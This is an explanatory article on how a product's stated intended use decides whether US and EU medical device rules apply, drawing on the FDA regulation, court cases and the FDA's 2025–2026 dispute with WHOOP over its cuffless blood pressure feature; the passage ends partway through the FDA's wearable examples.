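# How AI products avoid regulation through their stated intended use

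## Why a product's stated purpose decides which rules apply

A product's intended use is the purpose its maker or seller means it to serve. Many regulatory laws apply to a product only if its maker intends a regulated use. Medical device law has the most developed version of this test. A sensor or software program becomes a medical device, with all the duties that brings, when a firm offers it for diagnosing or treating disease. The test is much older than artificial intelligence, but it is harder to apply to AI products. One chatbot can discuss a recipe, a chest pain and a pension in the same conversation, and the company that sells it writes the description that largely determines its legal status.

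Regulators look at a product's purpose because many objects have both regulated and unregulated uses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, has no authority over silicone for industrial use, but it gained authority when a clinic operator injected liquid silicone into people to enlarge their buttocks or breasts. FDA described this case when it revised its rule on intended use in 2021. It also quoted parallels from outside medicine. A glass pipe counts as drug paraphernalia only when someone means it for drugs, and a car comes under the Federal Aviation Administration only if someone means it to fly.

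The other reason is that considering purpose keeps the number of products a regulator must review manageable. The World Health Organization estimates that there are some two million kinds of medical device on the world market, counting only products their makers intended as devices. A regulator that reviewed everything somebody might use in medicine would also have to cover kitchen scales, torches and spreadsheets. *A Question of Intent* (2021), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls intended use a cornerstone of FDA's scheme because it determines whether and how the agency regulates a product as a drug or device.

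### The American definition

Congress defined "device" in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*. A device is an instrument, apparatus, machine, implant or similar article, including its parts and accessories, that meets any one of these conditions:

- an official US compendium of medical products recognises it;
- its intended use is the diagnosis of disease or other conditions, or the cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease;
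- its intended effect is on the structure or any function of the body.

A medical device must also not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism, as drugs do. Since 2016 the definition has excluded certain software functions, including some that encourage a healthy lifestyle.

Neighbouring definitions also depend on intent. A cream is a cosmetic if the seller means it to beautify and a drug if the seller means it to treat a disease, and it can be both. Congress could have used a function-based rule, which depends on what a product can do and not on what its maker says it is for. It did so for colour additives, which the same section of the U.S. Code defines as substances *capable* of imparting colour to food, drugs or cosmetics, except where the government finds that they are used solely for another purpose.

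The current FDA regulation, 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. This is the intent that the evidence shows, whatever the maker privately had in mind or later says. The regulation names three kinds of evidence that can show it.

The maker's own statements come first, including labelling claims, advertising, and anything the firm or its representatives say or write. A claim here means any statement by the maker about what the product does or is for.

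A product's design or composition can also be evidence of its intended use. One of FDA's examples is a stent whose size suits a different use from the one its maker states. Another is a spacer that its maker says will release one liquid, but whose holes are the right size for a thicker liquid with a different active ingredient.

The remaining kind is the circumstances of distribution, such as who buys the product and how the seller supplies it. These can include the maker's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose not stated on the label or in the advertising.

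In comments on the draft rule, some companies and trade groups argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. FDA refused, explaining in the rule's preamble, *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (Federal Register, 2021), that a firm could then escape regulation by omitting the claims or by printing untrue ones such as "not for human use". The agency conceded that claims matter more for some products than for others. Honey has no therapeutic effect of its own, so it becomes a drug only if a seller claims it cures something, whereas a substance with a known effect on the body can be a drug without any such claim. Software is probably closer to honey, because it has no pharmacology and a breathing exercise looks the same whether the user is tired or ill. That may be why wording matters so much in the AI cases, although an app's features can still reveal its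 purpose.

A manufacturer's knowledge is the most contested part of the regulation because doctors often lawfully use products off-label, meaning for a purpose that the maker has not stated or had authorised. Until 2021, the regulation contained a sentence that seemed to make a manufacturer who knew of such a use responsible for labelling the device for it. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* reproduces that sentence. FDA proposed removing it in 2015, issued a replacement in 2017 that never took effect, and removed it in August 2021. Now, a firm's knowledge that health care providers prescribe or use its device for a new purpose does not by itself establish that the firm intends that use.

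That protection covers only devices that FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and it concerns use by health care providers. The text contains no comparable protection for the maker of a product that has never been through FDA and that consumers use on their own.

A product's intended use can also change along the supply chain. Under the eCFR text, a distributor that sells an article for uses its maker did not intend is responsible for labelling that fits the new uses. This would seem to apply to a company that takes a general AI model and sells it as a diagnostic tool.

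### The European definition

European law, like British law, uses the term "intended purpose". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, defines a medical device as an article that the manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose, and it explicitly includes software. The purposes include diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment and alleviation of disease.

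Article 2(12) then defines intended purpose through the manufacturer's own materials: the label, the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's file of evidence that the device is safe and works). The list does not include the device's design, the circumstances of its sale or the behaviour of its users. As worded, the European test gives the manufacturer more control over what counts as the intended purpose than the American test does.

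Manufacturers do not fully control whether their product counts as a medical device. Sales statements count alongside the label, so a careless advertisement can make a product a medical device even if its label was carefully worded. National authorities decide doubtful cases, and the European Commission can settle a product's status for the whole Union. The Regulation also covers certain products with no medical purpose, such as dermal fillers and coloured contact lenses, because they resemble medical devices in how they work and in their risks. For most software, though, the relevant passage is recital 19, part of the explanatory preamble. It excludes software for general purposes from the definition of a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting, and also excludes software meant for lifestyle and well-being.

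The reliance on stated purpose seems likely to last. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad simplification of the medical device rules. Its draft rewrites several definitions in Article 2 but doesn't change point 12, which defines intended purpose. The draft would also let makers and authorities ask an expert panel whether a product is a device. Parliament's health committee has adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that the full chamber would vote in December.

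### What a maker gains by staying outside

When a product counts as a medical device, its maker takes on a series of duties. The American ones appear in FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document on low-risk health products. The maker must register with the agency, list the device, follow device labelling rules, run a quality system for design and manufacture, and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Many devices also need premarket review, often through a notification showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. In the EU, the maker must run quality and risk management systems, provide clinical evidence, monitor the device after sale and report incidents. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a private inspection body called a notified body checks compliance before sale.

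The European Commission has described the EU's device assessment procedures as costly, lengthy and unpredictable. A small developer whose app could go on sale this week as a wellbeing product therefore has a reason to sell it as one. Consumer protection law and other laws still apply to such an app, but no device regulator reviews it before it goes on sale.

### One app, three labels

An app might lead the user through breathing exercises, log sleep and exercise, and send reminders. Its maker can describe it in at least three ways, all drawing on examples in the FDA guidance.

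| What the maker says | Status in US law | Duties under device law |
|---|---|---|
| It helps users "manage stress" | Not a device | None |
| As part of a healthy lifestyle, it "may help living well with anxiety" | Possibly a device, under enforcement discretion | None that FDA intends to enforce |
| It "helps treat an anxiety disorder" | A device | All that apply to its class, with premarket review unless exempt |

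The app's code is the same in every row. The claim about stress mentions no disease, so the app falls within the healthy-lifestyle software that Congress removed from the device definition in 2016. The claim about anxiety mentions a condition, and the statutory exclusion covers only software unrelated to disease, so the maker relies instead on enforcement discretion, a regulator's decision not to enforce rules that may apply. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) divides software between the exclusion and enforcement discretion in this way, but only if the product is low-risk. The claim must also closely match one of two phrases FDA looks for, either that the product "may help living well with" the condition or that it may help to lower the risk of getting it. If the maker promises treatment, the policy does not cover the app.

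The first two labels place equally little burden on the maker today, but they are not equally secure, because only Congress can narrow a statutory exclusion, while FDA can revise its own nonbinding guidance. The Medical Device Regulation has no counterpart to the middle row, so a European authority would have to decide whether "living well with anxiety" describes a lifestyle or the alleviation of an illness. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the 2026 guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products, so a maker who adds a chatbot to this app has less guidance to follow.

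### Narrow labels, contradicted disclaimers and silence

Some products escape regulation through their description without any trickery. A maker may build a product for one purpose, test it for that purpose and label it accordingly, knowing that a few customers will use it for something else. Regulators want makers to label products this narrowly, since the label then tells buyers what the evidence supports. FDA allows for this in software. The agency may leave a device function unreviewed if the maker has locked it and has not asked for authorisation of it, but the maker must obtain any necessary authorisation before unlocking it.

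A disclaimer states that a product is not meant for some use, such as "not intended for diagnosis", but the product's design can contradict it. Suppose the breathing app carried that disclaimer but also gave users a clinical anxiety questionnaire and returned a severity grade. In the United States, the questionnaire would itself be evidence of intent, and American courts have repeatedly disregarded labels that the facts contradicted. In Europe, an argument that the app is intended for diagnosis would have to rely mainly on the maker's own words, though these might well include a screen that presents the grade as a measure of illness.

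Some companies neither claim nor disclaim a medical purpose for their product. A word processor is one such product. The general-purpose chatbot, a conversational AI product offered for many tasks, was another, at least when it first went on sale. Recital 19 of the European Regulation fits it closely. In the United States, the lawyers Zegarelli and Herling argued in *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In* (2023) that FDA could not regulate such a chatbot as a device unless the company promoted or encouraged medical use, even if the company knew that people were asking for medical advice. They relied on the US regulation's protection for firms that merely know of an unapproved use.

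That reading seems too generous to the companies. The protection applies to devices already authorised or exempt, and to use by health care providers. A chatbot that patients consult directly meets neither condition, so its maker's knowledge of that use could still be evidence of intent. It is uncertain how much this knowledge would prove if the maker had not promoted the use, and the question matters more as medical use of chatbots grows and makers can measure it.

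### Foreseeable misuse counts only after entry

Device law considers how people actually use a product after the product's stated purpose has decided which rules apply. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires the maker to document both the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is unintended use that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The maker must then identify the hazards of each and control the risks. Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation imposes a similar duty by law, and the European definition of an incident includes user errors caused by a device's layout.

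American law has a version of the same idea in its rules on misleading labels. Under the U.S. Code, a label can mislead by leaving out important facts about the consequences of using the product, either as the label prescribes or in a way that is "customary or usual".

Stated purpose still matters here because it determines what the maker must prove the device can do. A European clinical evaluation, for instance, tests safety and performance when people use the device as the manufacturer intended. But safety planning must also cover other ways people might use it. A maker who sells the breathing app as a treatment for an anxiety disorder must consider the user who relies on it instead of seeing a doctor, or who mistakes a heart attack for a panic attack and opens the app. Device law doesn't require this planning from a maker who sells the same app for managing stress, even though the same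 people may download it for the same reasons.

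## Cigarettes, nitrous oxide and research equipment: what courts accept as proof of intent

FDA's regulation lets the agency infer intended use from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale as well as from the maker's words, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough. Courts have had to decide that, mostly in drug cases. Their reasoning also applies to devices because the statutory definitions of both drugs and devices cover products meant to affect the structure or function of the body, and FDA's intended-use regulations for the two have nearly identical wording.

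### Cigarettes without health claims

In May 1977 the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) and thirteen other petitioners asked FDA to regulate cigarettes containing nicotine as drugs or devices and to restrict their sale to pharmacies. They argued that smokers use cigarettes to affect their bodies, which would bring cigarettes within the definition of a drug. FDA's commissioner, Donald Kennedy, refused, writing that smokers' reasons for smoking were not evidence of what the manufacturers intended. The agency had regulated cigarettes only when sellers made health claims for them, as with the 1950s brand Trim Reducing-Aid Cigarettes.

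ASH sued and lost in the D.C. Circuit. The case, *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (1980), is the main American authority on consumer use as proof of intent. The court accepted that evidence of consumers' behaviour can count if it is strong enough to justify an inference about the seller's intent. ASH had supplied no advertisements, labels or other evidence about the sellers, so its case depended on consumer use alone. The court held that, in such a case, consumers must use the product "predominantly and in fact nearly exclusively" for the regulated purpose. ASH had not shown this for cigarettes, and the judges thought that it arguably could not.

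The statute's breadth helps explain such a strict test. Almost anything that stimulates the senses affects some bodily function, and a government lawyer told the Senate in 1969 that pistols and bullets do too. The judges also relied on hearings from 1934, in which FDA's chief, W. G. Campbell, said a chiropractor's table would come under the law only if its maker claimed it cured illnesses. They concluded that FDA's authority depended mainly on what manufacturers claim about their products.

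The legislative history is mixed. The court cited a 1935 Senate report for the idea that a manufacturer can determine a product's use through its sales representations. In its 2021 rule, FDA quoted another sentence from the same page, according to which a product's use determines its legal category. It also quoted a 1976 House report that allowed the government to consider use in deciding whether something is a device.

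The near-exclusive test governs only cases that rest on consumer use alone, and the court did not say how much consumer use FDA would need to show if it also had other evidence, such as a suggestive advertisement. The court was also reviewing a refusal to regulate, and it deferred to a position that FDA had held for decades and repeatedly explained to Congress. In separate footnotes, the court said that FDA could change that position if it gave reasons and left open whether cigarettes were devices.

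### Foreseeable use reaches the Supreme Court

In 1996, FDA changed its position and classified cigarettes and smokeless tobacco as combination products, made up of a drug (nicotine) and the device components that deliver it. In its explanation, which FindLaw reproduces, the agency said the evidence had changed since the ASH case. Scientists now agreed that nicotine was addictive, and thousands of pages of internal company documents had come to light.

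The Justice Department's *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. Petition* listed FDA's findings that nicotine satisfies an addiction and acts as a sedative, a stimulant and an appetite suppressant. Another Justice Department brief grouped the new evidence of intent under foreseeability, consumer use and the manufacturers' own intent. Foreseeability was the most ambitious of these arguments because it requires neither a claim nor a secret plan. On this view, a company that can predict why customers will use its product intends that use. At the Supreme Court, Solicitor General Seth Waxman opened with FDA's finding that manufacturers knew about nicotine's effects on the body.

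According to the Federalist Society's *Tobacco-Free FDA*, the trial judge, Judge Osteen, held that FDA could reasonably treat nicotine as a drug with an intended use, and a cigarette's blend, filter and ventilation as a device for delivering it. An appeals court reversed his ruling in August 1998.

FDA lost again, by five votes to four, in the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000). The majority held that Congress had meant to exclude tobacco from the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and regulate it under a separate scheme, according to Ballotpedia's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown and Williamson Tobacco Corporation*. The Act had always been a poor fit for tobacco. In 1972, an FDA commissioner told the Senate that if cigarettes were drugs, they would have to be taken off the market because nobody could prove them safe.

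The majority expressly declined to decide whether evidence of intended use can go beyond a maker's claims. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, pointed out that the statute says "intended", not "claimed". When a commenter on the 2021 rule said courts had "roundly rejected" FDA's approach in the tobacco litigation, the agency correctly replied that the majority had never reached the issue. A dissent isn't binding, so the case neither establishes nor rules out an argument from foreseeable use. Congress later gave FDA authority over tobacco through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which superseded the ruling, as the O'Connor Institute's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* notes.

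### Nitrous oxide without labels

In June 2001 an undercover police officer bought balloons of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, from several people in the car park at a rock concert in Washington. Prosecutors charged the sellers with distributing a misbranded prescription drug. The sellers argued that the balloons had no labels and that they had made no claims about the gas, so nothing showed that it was a drug.

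Chief Judge Thomas Hogan rejected that argument in *United States v. Travia* (2001). He reasoned that the sellers had no need to label or advertise because buyers could tell what they needed to know from the setting. The lack of labels might even strengthen the evidence that the sellers meant to sell a mind-altering drug without a prescription. Hogan cited the ASH decision for the point that consumers' intent is relevant when it helps to show the seller's.

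This was a trial court's preliminary ruling. A magistrate judge had dismissed the charges on a different ground, that the Act did not cover street sellers, and Hogan reinstated them. He therefore decided only what the government's allegations would show if true, and he called the case "obviously unique".

Other courts have nevertheless similarly looked beyond sellers' words, and FDA's 2021 preamble collects their decisions. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, called the Last Place on Earth sold synthetic marijuana as incense and potpourri labeled "not for human consumption". Another seller offered the active ingredients of Viagra and Cialis online "for research only". In both cases, the judge told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information, and the jury convicted the defendants. That information includes any disclaimer, which jurors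 are free to disbelieve.

One of the cases concerned a medical device, latex gloves. The manufacturer argued that it did not intend them for medical procedures, but in 1992 a federal court in Puerto Rico found overwhelming evidence that it did. The only customer, the US government, bought the gloves solely for medical use, and the cornstarch stored with them was a type that manufacturers used only with medical gloves.

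These cases were easier than most software cases will be, because in each one the product had a known effect on the body or the customer had an obvious medical purpose. A sale through an app store is weaker evidence of intended use than a sale in a stadium car park, since the same listing reaches people who are curious, worried or ill. A sale to a hospital's cardiology department would be much better evidence of a medical purpose.

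FDA also looks for intent in details that a company may not think of as claims. The preamble gives the example of a device called "CardioCalm", a name that implies an effect on the heart. In a 2012 letter to an importer's lawyer, the agency relied partly on a pattern of edits to the importer's website and blog that deleted references to the amount of a psychoactive ingredient in the product. These are agency positions, not court holdings, but they suggest that deleting a medical claim from a website may not remove the evidence of intent.

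### Whom the 2021 amendment protects

In 2021, FDA deleted from its regulation a sentence that covered even a manufacturer that knew only of facts that would put it on notice of an off-label use. Reed Smith's *FDA clarifies evidence and knowledge requirements in intended use final rule* quotes the deleted sentence. Under the current regulation, FDA will not infer a new use for an authorised product "based solely on" the firm's knowledge of what health care providers do.

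The word "solely" limits the protection, because a company's knowledge of how people use its authorised device can still count as evidence of intent when combined with other evidence. One commenter asked FDA to delete the word for this reason, but FDA kept it and confirmed that reading. FDA also refused to limit the relevance of knowledge to cases where off-label use is widespread and the company's promotion is a main cause.

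A footnote in the preamble confirms that the protection does not cover a product that has never been lawful for any medical use. The preamble defines health care providers as people a state has licensed or otherwise authorised to prescribe, order, administer or use medical products professionally.

FDA's reasons for the clause do not fit consumer apps either. The agency generally lets doctors use lawfully marketed products according to their medical judgement, and it does not want that use alone to create new duties for the manufacturer. When a consumer relies on an unauthorised product, no clinician's judgement is involved and the maker has not met the device requirements for any use.

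Even without the clause, Zegarelli and Herling may be right that knowledge of medical use cannot by itself make a chatbot a device, because FDA would still have to persuade a court that the knowledge proves intent. The D.C. Circuit required near-exclusive use when there was no other evidence, and medical use of a chatbot falls far short of that if people also ask it about recipes, homework and holidays.

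### Research equipment in Europe

The leading European dispute concerned ActiveTwo, a system made by the Dutch company BioSemi. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) describes it as recording electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles for researchers studying cognition. Hospitals record the same kinds of signal to diagnose epilepsy and heart disease, so the product did much the same thing as a medical device. Another company, Brain Products, sued BioSemi in Germany.

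The difficulty was the definition of a medical device in the directive then in force, which Mondaq's *Court of Justice clarifies meaning of medical device* reproduces. Some of the purposes it listed referred to disease, injury or handicap, but another was simply the investigation of a physiological process, and ActiveTwo did investigate such processes. In *Messgerät* (2011), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) asked the EU Court of Justice to interpret the definition.

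The EU court ruled in November 2012 that a product is outside the directive if its manufacturer does not intend it for a medical purpose, even if the product matches the directive's wording. According to Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole*, the decision would help end confusion in which even toothbrushes and false nails had counted as medical devices. The ruling also means that a sensor does not become a medical device in Europe merely because it measures something doctors use in diagnosis.

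The same court ruled on the subject again on 2 July 2026 in *Diagramm Halbach*, a case about blank wristbands for identifying hospital patients. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the case began with an unfair competition claim against a distributor that had sold the wristbands without checking for the EU's conformity marking. Sellers often advertise such wristbands as improving patient safety, according to Heuking's *The CJEU on Intended Purpose under the MDR* (2026), but the court held that this did not make them medical devices. The product must also objectively perform one of the medical functions listed in the Medical Device Regulation, as Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device?* (2026) explains.

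The law firm Sidley considers the judgment helpful for classifying AI-enabled tools. The judgment probably helps companies more than regulators. The court treated function as an additional requirement, which excluded a product whose advertising sounded medical. It did not hold that function alone can bring a product under the rules when its maker disclaims any medical purpose, and *Brain Products* suggests that it cannot.

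### How far a regulator can look past the label

American law supports considering all the relevant evidence of intent but giving some kinds more weight than others. A medical claim can be enough to prove intent by itself. A disclaimer or the absence of claims does not protect a seller when other facts show a medical purpose. Design is strong evidence when a feature makes sense only for the regulated use. The setting can take the place of a claim if both buyer and seller understand from it what the product is for. Known use can support an inference of intent from any of these, but if FDA relies on consumer use alone, that use must be nearly exclusive.

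European law gives regulators less room. The maker's claims largely determine a product's intended purpose, and after *Diagramm Halbach* the product must also perform a medical function. Neither EU judgment makes known use by customers a substitute for the maker's own medical purpose.

The US Supreme Court has not decided whether foreseeable use alone can prove intent. It is also unclear how to apply the near-exclusive test to software with many functions. Health questions may be a small share of what people ask a chatbot but nearly all of what they ask in its health section, and the ASH court had no reason to decide whether the test applies to a whole product or to one part of it.

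The ASH court distinguished evidence about consumers from evidence about sellers, but a company that counts its users' medical questions and plans new features around them has produced both. Safety work is also ambiguous evidence of intent. FDA has said it would not treat a drug company's safety warnings to health care providers about an unapproved use as evidence that the company intends that use. It has not said whether the same applies to a developer that trains a chatbot to answer medical questions more safely.

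## The WHOOP blood pressure feature and the US wellness policy

In May 2025 WHOOP, a Boston company that makes a screenless fitness band, was selling a new feature called Blood Pressure Insights. Each morning the feature estimates the wearer's systolic pressure (the pressure in the arteries when the heart beats) and diastolic pressure (the pressure between beats). Doctors use these two numbers to diagnose hypertension (high blood pressure). WHOOP had no FDA authorisation for the feature and said it didn't need any because it sold the feature for wellness. FDA disagreed, and the dispute lasted until June 2026.

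The cuffless band shines light into the skin and records how blood flow changes with each pulse, a method called photoplethysmography. According to WHOOP's launch article, a model then estimates morning blood pressure from the shape of the pulse wave during sleep, along with heart rate, recovery metrics and demographic factors. The company trained and validated the model on 32,000 sleep sessions from more than 11,000 users, comparing its estimates with cuff readings taken shortly after waking. New users have to enter a reading from an ordinary cuff before the feature works. The article ended with a disclaimer that the feature was not a medical device and could not diagnose or manage medical conditions.

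### The Cures Act exclusion and the older wellness policy

WHOOP relied on section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the 21st Century Cures Act added in December 2016. Under that provision, a software function is not a device if its maker intends it "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is "unrelated" to diagnosing, preventing, easing, treating or curing any disease or condition. The second requirement was the harder one for a blood pressure estimate to meet.

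FDA's wellness policy is older than the statute. *Refresh on General Wellness*, an FDA webinar (Roberts and Deoras, 2026), dates the first draft to January 2015 and the first final version to July 2016. FDA revised the policy in September 2019 to reflect the Cures Act. Unlike the exclusion, the policy also covers hardware.

The US wellness policy did not settle which body measurements a wellness product could report. As the law firm Covington recounts in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), FDA had announced that blood oxygen products could be wellness products, but it required clearance for blood pressure monitors, and for continuous glucose monitors even when the maker sold them for wellness.

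### The warning letter of July 2025

FDA officials met WHOOP on 15 May and 27 May 2025. On 2 June the company confirmed in writing that it was selling its blood pressure feature without authorisation. It argued that the feature was not meant for diagnosis or treatment, and that the Cures Act excluded it from regulation as a medical device in any case. After the meetings, WHOOP said it would keep selling the feature. On 14 July the FDA sent its *Warning Letter* (2025) to the company's chief executive, Will Ahmed.

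FDA and WHOOP agreed that the company intended people to use the feature to estimate their blood pressure. FDA argued that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing hypertension and hypotension, and concluded that WHOOP therefore intended the feature for diagnosis. The argument depends on this association, because WHOOP denied that the feature was intended for diagnosis.

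FDA supported that step with its past practice. It had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels never mention diagnosing hypertension, and its classification rule for such monitors doesn't mention it either. FDA reasoned that if those products are devices without a disease claim, WHOOP's feature is too, even though it showed a daily range and midpoint instead of an immediate reading like an ordinary monitor.

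FDA next considered the feature's design and wording. The app displayed the estimate on a gauge coloured green, yellow and orange to indicate a target range. WHOOP had also written that "higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep", which FDA took as a sign that the feature was meant to identify higher blood pressure. The company's website listed the feature as an example of "medical-grade" insights. FDA quoted that phrase in its summary of the facts but not in its legal argument. Blythe Karow, a medical technology consultant, nevertheless thought the phrase probably decided the outcome against WHOOP. In *WHOOP, There It Is*, Karow (2026) argued that a wellness product can collect medical-grade data, but that promising medical-grade *insights* implies diagnosis.

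FDA then held that the disclaimers could not outweigh a design whose only output was a blood pressure estimate. It cited evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, but did not describe that evidence. Karow objected that a regulator shouldn't classify a product based on anecdotes with no indication of how many users were involved.

Replies posted on WHOOP's member forum after the letter give some idea of what FDA may have had in mind. One member on medication for high blood pressure had hoped to take fewer manual readings. Another, also on medication, wanted a device that measured blood pressure around the clock. Both were disappointed with cuffless measurement, so their posts are better evidence of why people buy such a product than of how they use it. The posts fall far short of showing the nearly exclusive use that the D.C. Circuit required in the cigarette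 case, but FDA did not need to show that because it was not relying on consumer use alone.

FDA said the feature met neither condition of the Cures Act exclusion. First, it said the feature did not maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle because it implied a causal link between blood pressure and results such as poor sleep. This reason is weak, since many wellness products connect a measurement with how the user feels. Second, FDA said a blood pressure estimate is not "unrelated" to diagnosis. The statute's wording supports this reason, because "unrelated" is a strict standard that does not depend on what the maker intends.

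FDA also found that the feature was not low risk, so the wellness policy would not have covered it even if its purpose had been purely wellness. The agency was concerned about false reassurance. If a person with hypertension gets estimates that are too low, a doctor who later sees a high cuff reading may attribute it to "white coat" hypertension, a rise caused by the visit itself, and treat the patient late or never. Untreated hypertension can lead to stroke, heart attack and kidney failure, and it often has no symptoms that would make the patient doubt the band. FDA added that it actively regulates blood pressure monitors, and its policy treats such regulation as a sign that a product is not low risk.

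The letter gave WHOOP fifteen business days to reply and named seizure, injunction and civil penalties as possible next steps.

### WHOOP refuses to withdraw the feature

WHOOP responded publicly almost at once. Its *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* called the feature a wellness tool and said FDA's reading was inconsistent with the Cures Act. Members saw disclaimers when they set up the feature and again in the app. A spokesperson quoted in Newsio's *Whoop says FDA is overstepping its authority* (2025) compared blood pressure with heart rate variability and respiratory rate, which also have medical uses but which companies may report for wellness. Ahmed also complained on CNBC that FDA, for some reason, thought that blood pressure alone "can't be a wellness use case", as quoted in Morning Chalk Up's *WHOOP CEO Defends Blood Pressure Insights Despite FDA Warning* (2025).

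WHOOP also pointed out that FDA had not questioned the accuracy of its blood pressure estimates. FDA had indeed not alleged that they were inaccurate, but it had described how an inaccurate estimate could harm a patient, and it had never evaluated WHOOP's estimates. WHOOP knew what an evaluation involved because it had obtained clearance for its electrocardiogram feature.

In August the company said it would not disable the tool, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). On 16 September FDA widened its warning rather than going to court. In *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025), it told consumers to avoid every unauthorised smartwatch or ring feature that claims to measure blood pressure. It repeated that such products were neither solely for wellness nor low risk.

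This put the agency at odds with its own department. In June the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told a House committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. FDA Law Blog's *HHS Divided* (2025) noted the disconnect between his statements and FDA's actions.

### Was "inherent association" good law?

Three lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules criticized the theory within days of the letter. In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) argued that a product's status has long depended on its seller's claims, and that a test of inherent association would eliminate much of the wellness category. Their best example was the oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. FDA has separate product codes for oximeters sold for sport, aviation or wellness, while the same sensor sold for hospital use needs clearance. Yet low oxygen is surely as closely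 associated with disease as high blood pressure is. Heart-rate alerts on watches pose the same problem for the test, and a false reading from either product could also harm somebody.

Karow, who criticized WHOOP on other points, called the theory a stretch. By that logic, a bathroom scale would be a medical device because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. She also thought FDA had misread "higher" blood pressure, which can mean higher than the user's own baseline, as "high" blood pressure, which implies a clinical threshold. Garmin and Apple display heart rate and activity in colours similar to those of WHOOP's gauge.

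These objections seem right about the theory by itself. Inherent association is close to a function-based rule, under which a product that takes a measurement doctors use for diagnosis is a device whatever its maker says. But Congress wrote "intended for use in the diagnosis", and a company can intend its product to measure something without intending it to diagnose. The EU Court of Justice drew that distinction for BioSemi's research equipment.

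FDA's case also rested on the feature's design, which its intended-use regulation lets it consider. The gauge grades the reading against a target range instead of only reporting a number. Karow noticed that WHOOP left blood pressure out of its general health monitoring and sold it only in its most expensive membership, next to features that FDA had cleared as medical. The agency had not used this detail. Ahmed replied to the agency that "intended use is what matters". He was right, but the law infers intended use from evidence of this kind as well as from disclaimers.

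A court might have accepted the narrower argument, based on design, and rejected the broader one, but FDA changed the policy before any court could decide.

### The wellness policy of January 2026

FDA published the revised *General Wellness* guidance on 6 January 2026, the same day as new guidance on clinical decision support, and without a formal comment period. A trade group director and a lawyer quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market* believed the guidance was connected with the WHOOP letter. The guidance does not mention WHOOP. Marty Makary, FDA's commissioner at the time, said on television that a product "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation.

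The policy still has the same two basic requirements: a product's maker must intend it only for general wellness, and it must present a low risk to users and others. General wellness covers claims about weight, fitness, relaxation, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep and sexual function, as well as carefully worded claims about reducing the risk of a chronic disease or living well with it. A product fails the risk requirement if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people without specific controls. Therapy apps sold for wellbeing rely on the same two requirements.

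What was new was a passage on sensors. FDA may now treat a product that estimates blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart rate variability as a wellness product if the maker means the output solely for wellness and the product meets six conditions:

- it is non-invasive and not implanted;
- it involves no technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply;
- its maker does not intend it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, prevent or treat a disease or condition;
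- its maker does not intend it to replace a device that FDA has authorised;
- nothing it claims, does or displays prompts or guides specific clinical action or medical management;
- it shows no values that mimic clinical ones, unless testing or published research has validated them.

A product that meets these conditions may display values, ranges and trends and relate them to sleep, stress or recovery, which is a fair description of what WHOOP wanted to do. Five features disqualify a product, whether they appear in its labelling, advertising, interface or functions:

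1. references to specific diseases, clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds;
2. alerts or prompts that recommend or require specific clinical action;
3. treatment guidance meant to inform or direct medical management;
4. claims of clinical accuracy, clinical equivalence or medical grade, or claims to replace an authorised device;
5. statements that the product is for diagnosing, screening for, monitoring or managing a disease.

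The first item, read literally, would rule out the "living well with" claims that the same document permits. In FDA's February webinar, Roberts and Deoras explained that permitted disease references are an exception.

When a reading falls outside the range suitable for wellness use, which the guidance does not define, the product may also tell the user that seeing a health professional could be helpful. The notification cannot name a disease, call the reading abnormal or diagnostic, give a clinical threshold or recommend treatment, and it cannot be part of continuing alerts for managing a condition. Covington asked how a company could write such a notification, since telling users that a reading is out of range suggests that it is abnormal.

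#### Three wearables

FDA illustrated the new passage with three products. The first, which is very close to WHOOP's, is a wrist-worn band for activity and recovery that reports sleep and uses light to measure pulse rate and blood pressure. It qualifies only if the maker has validated the blood pressure values and no claim implies medical or clinical use.

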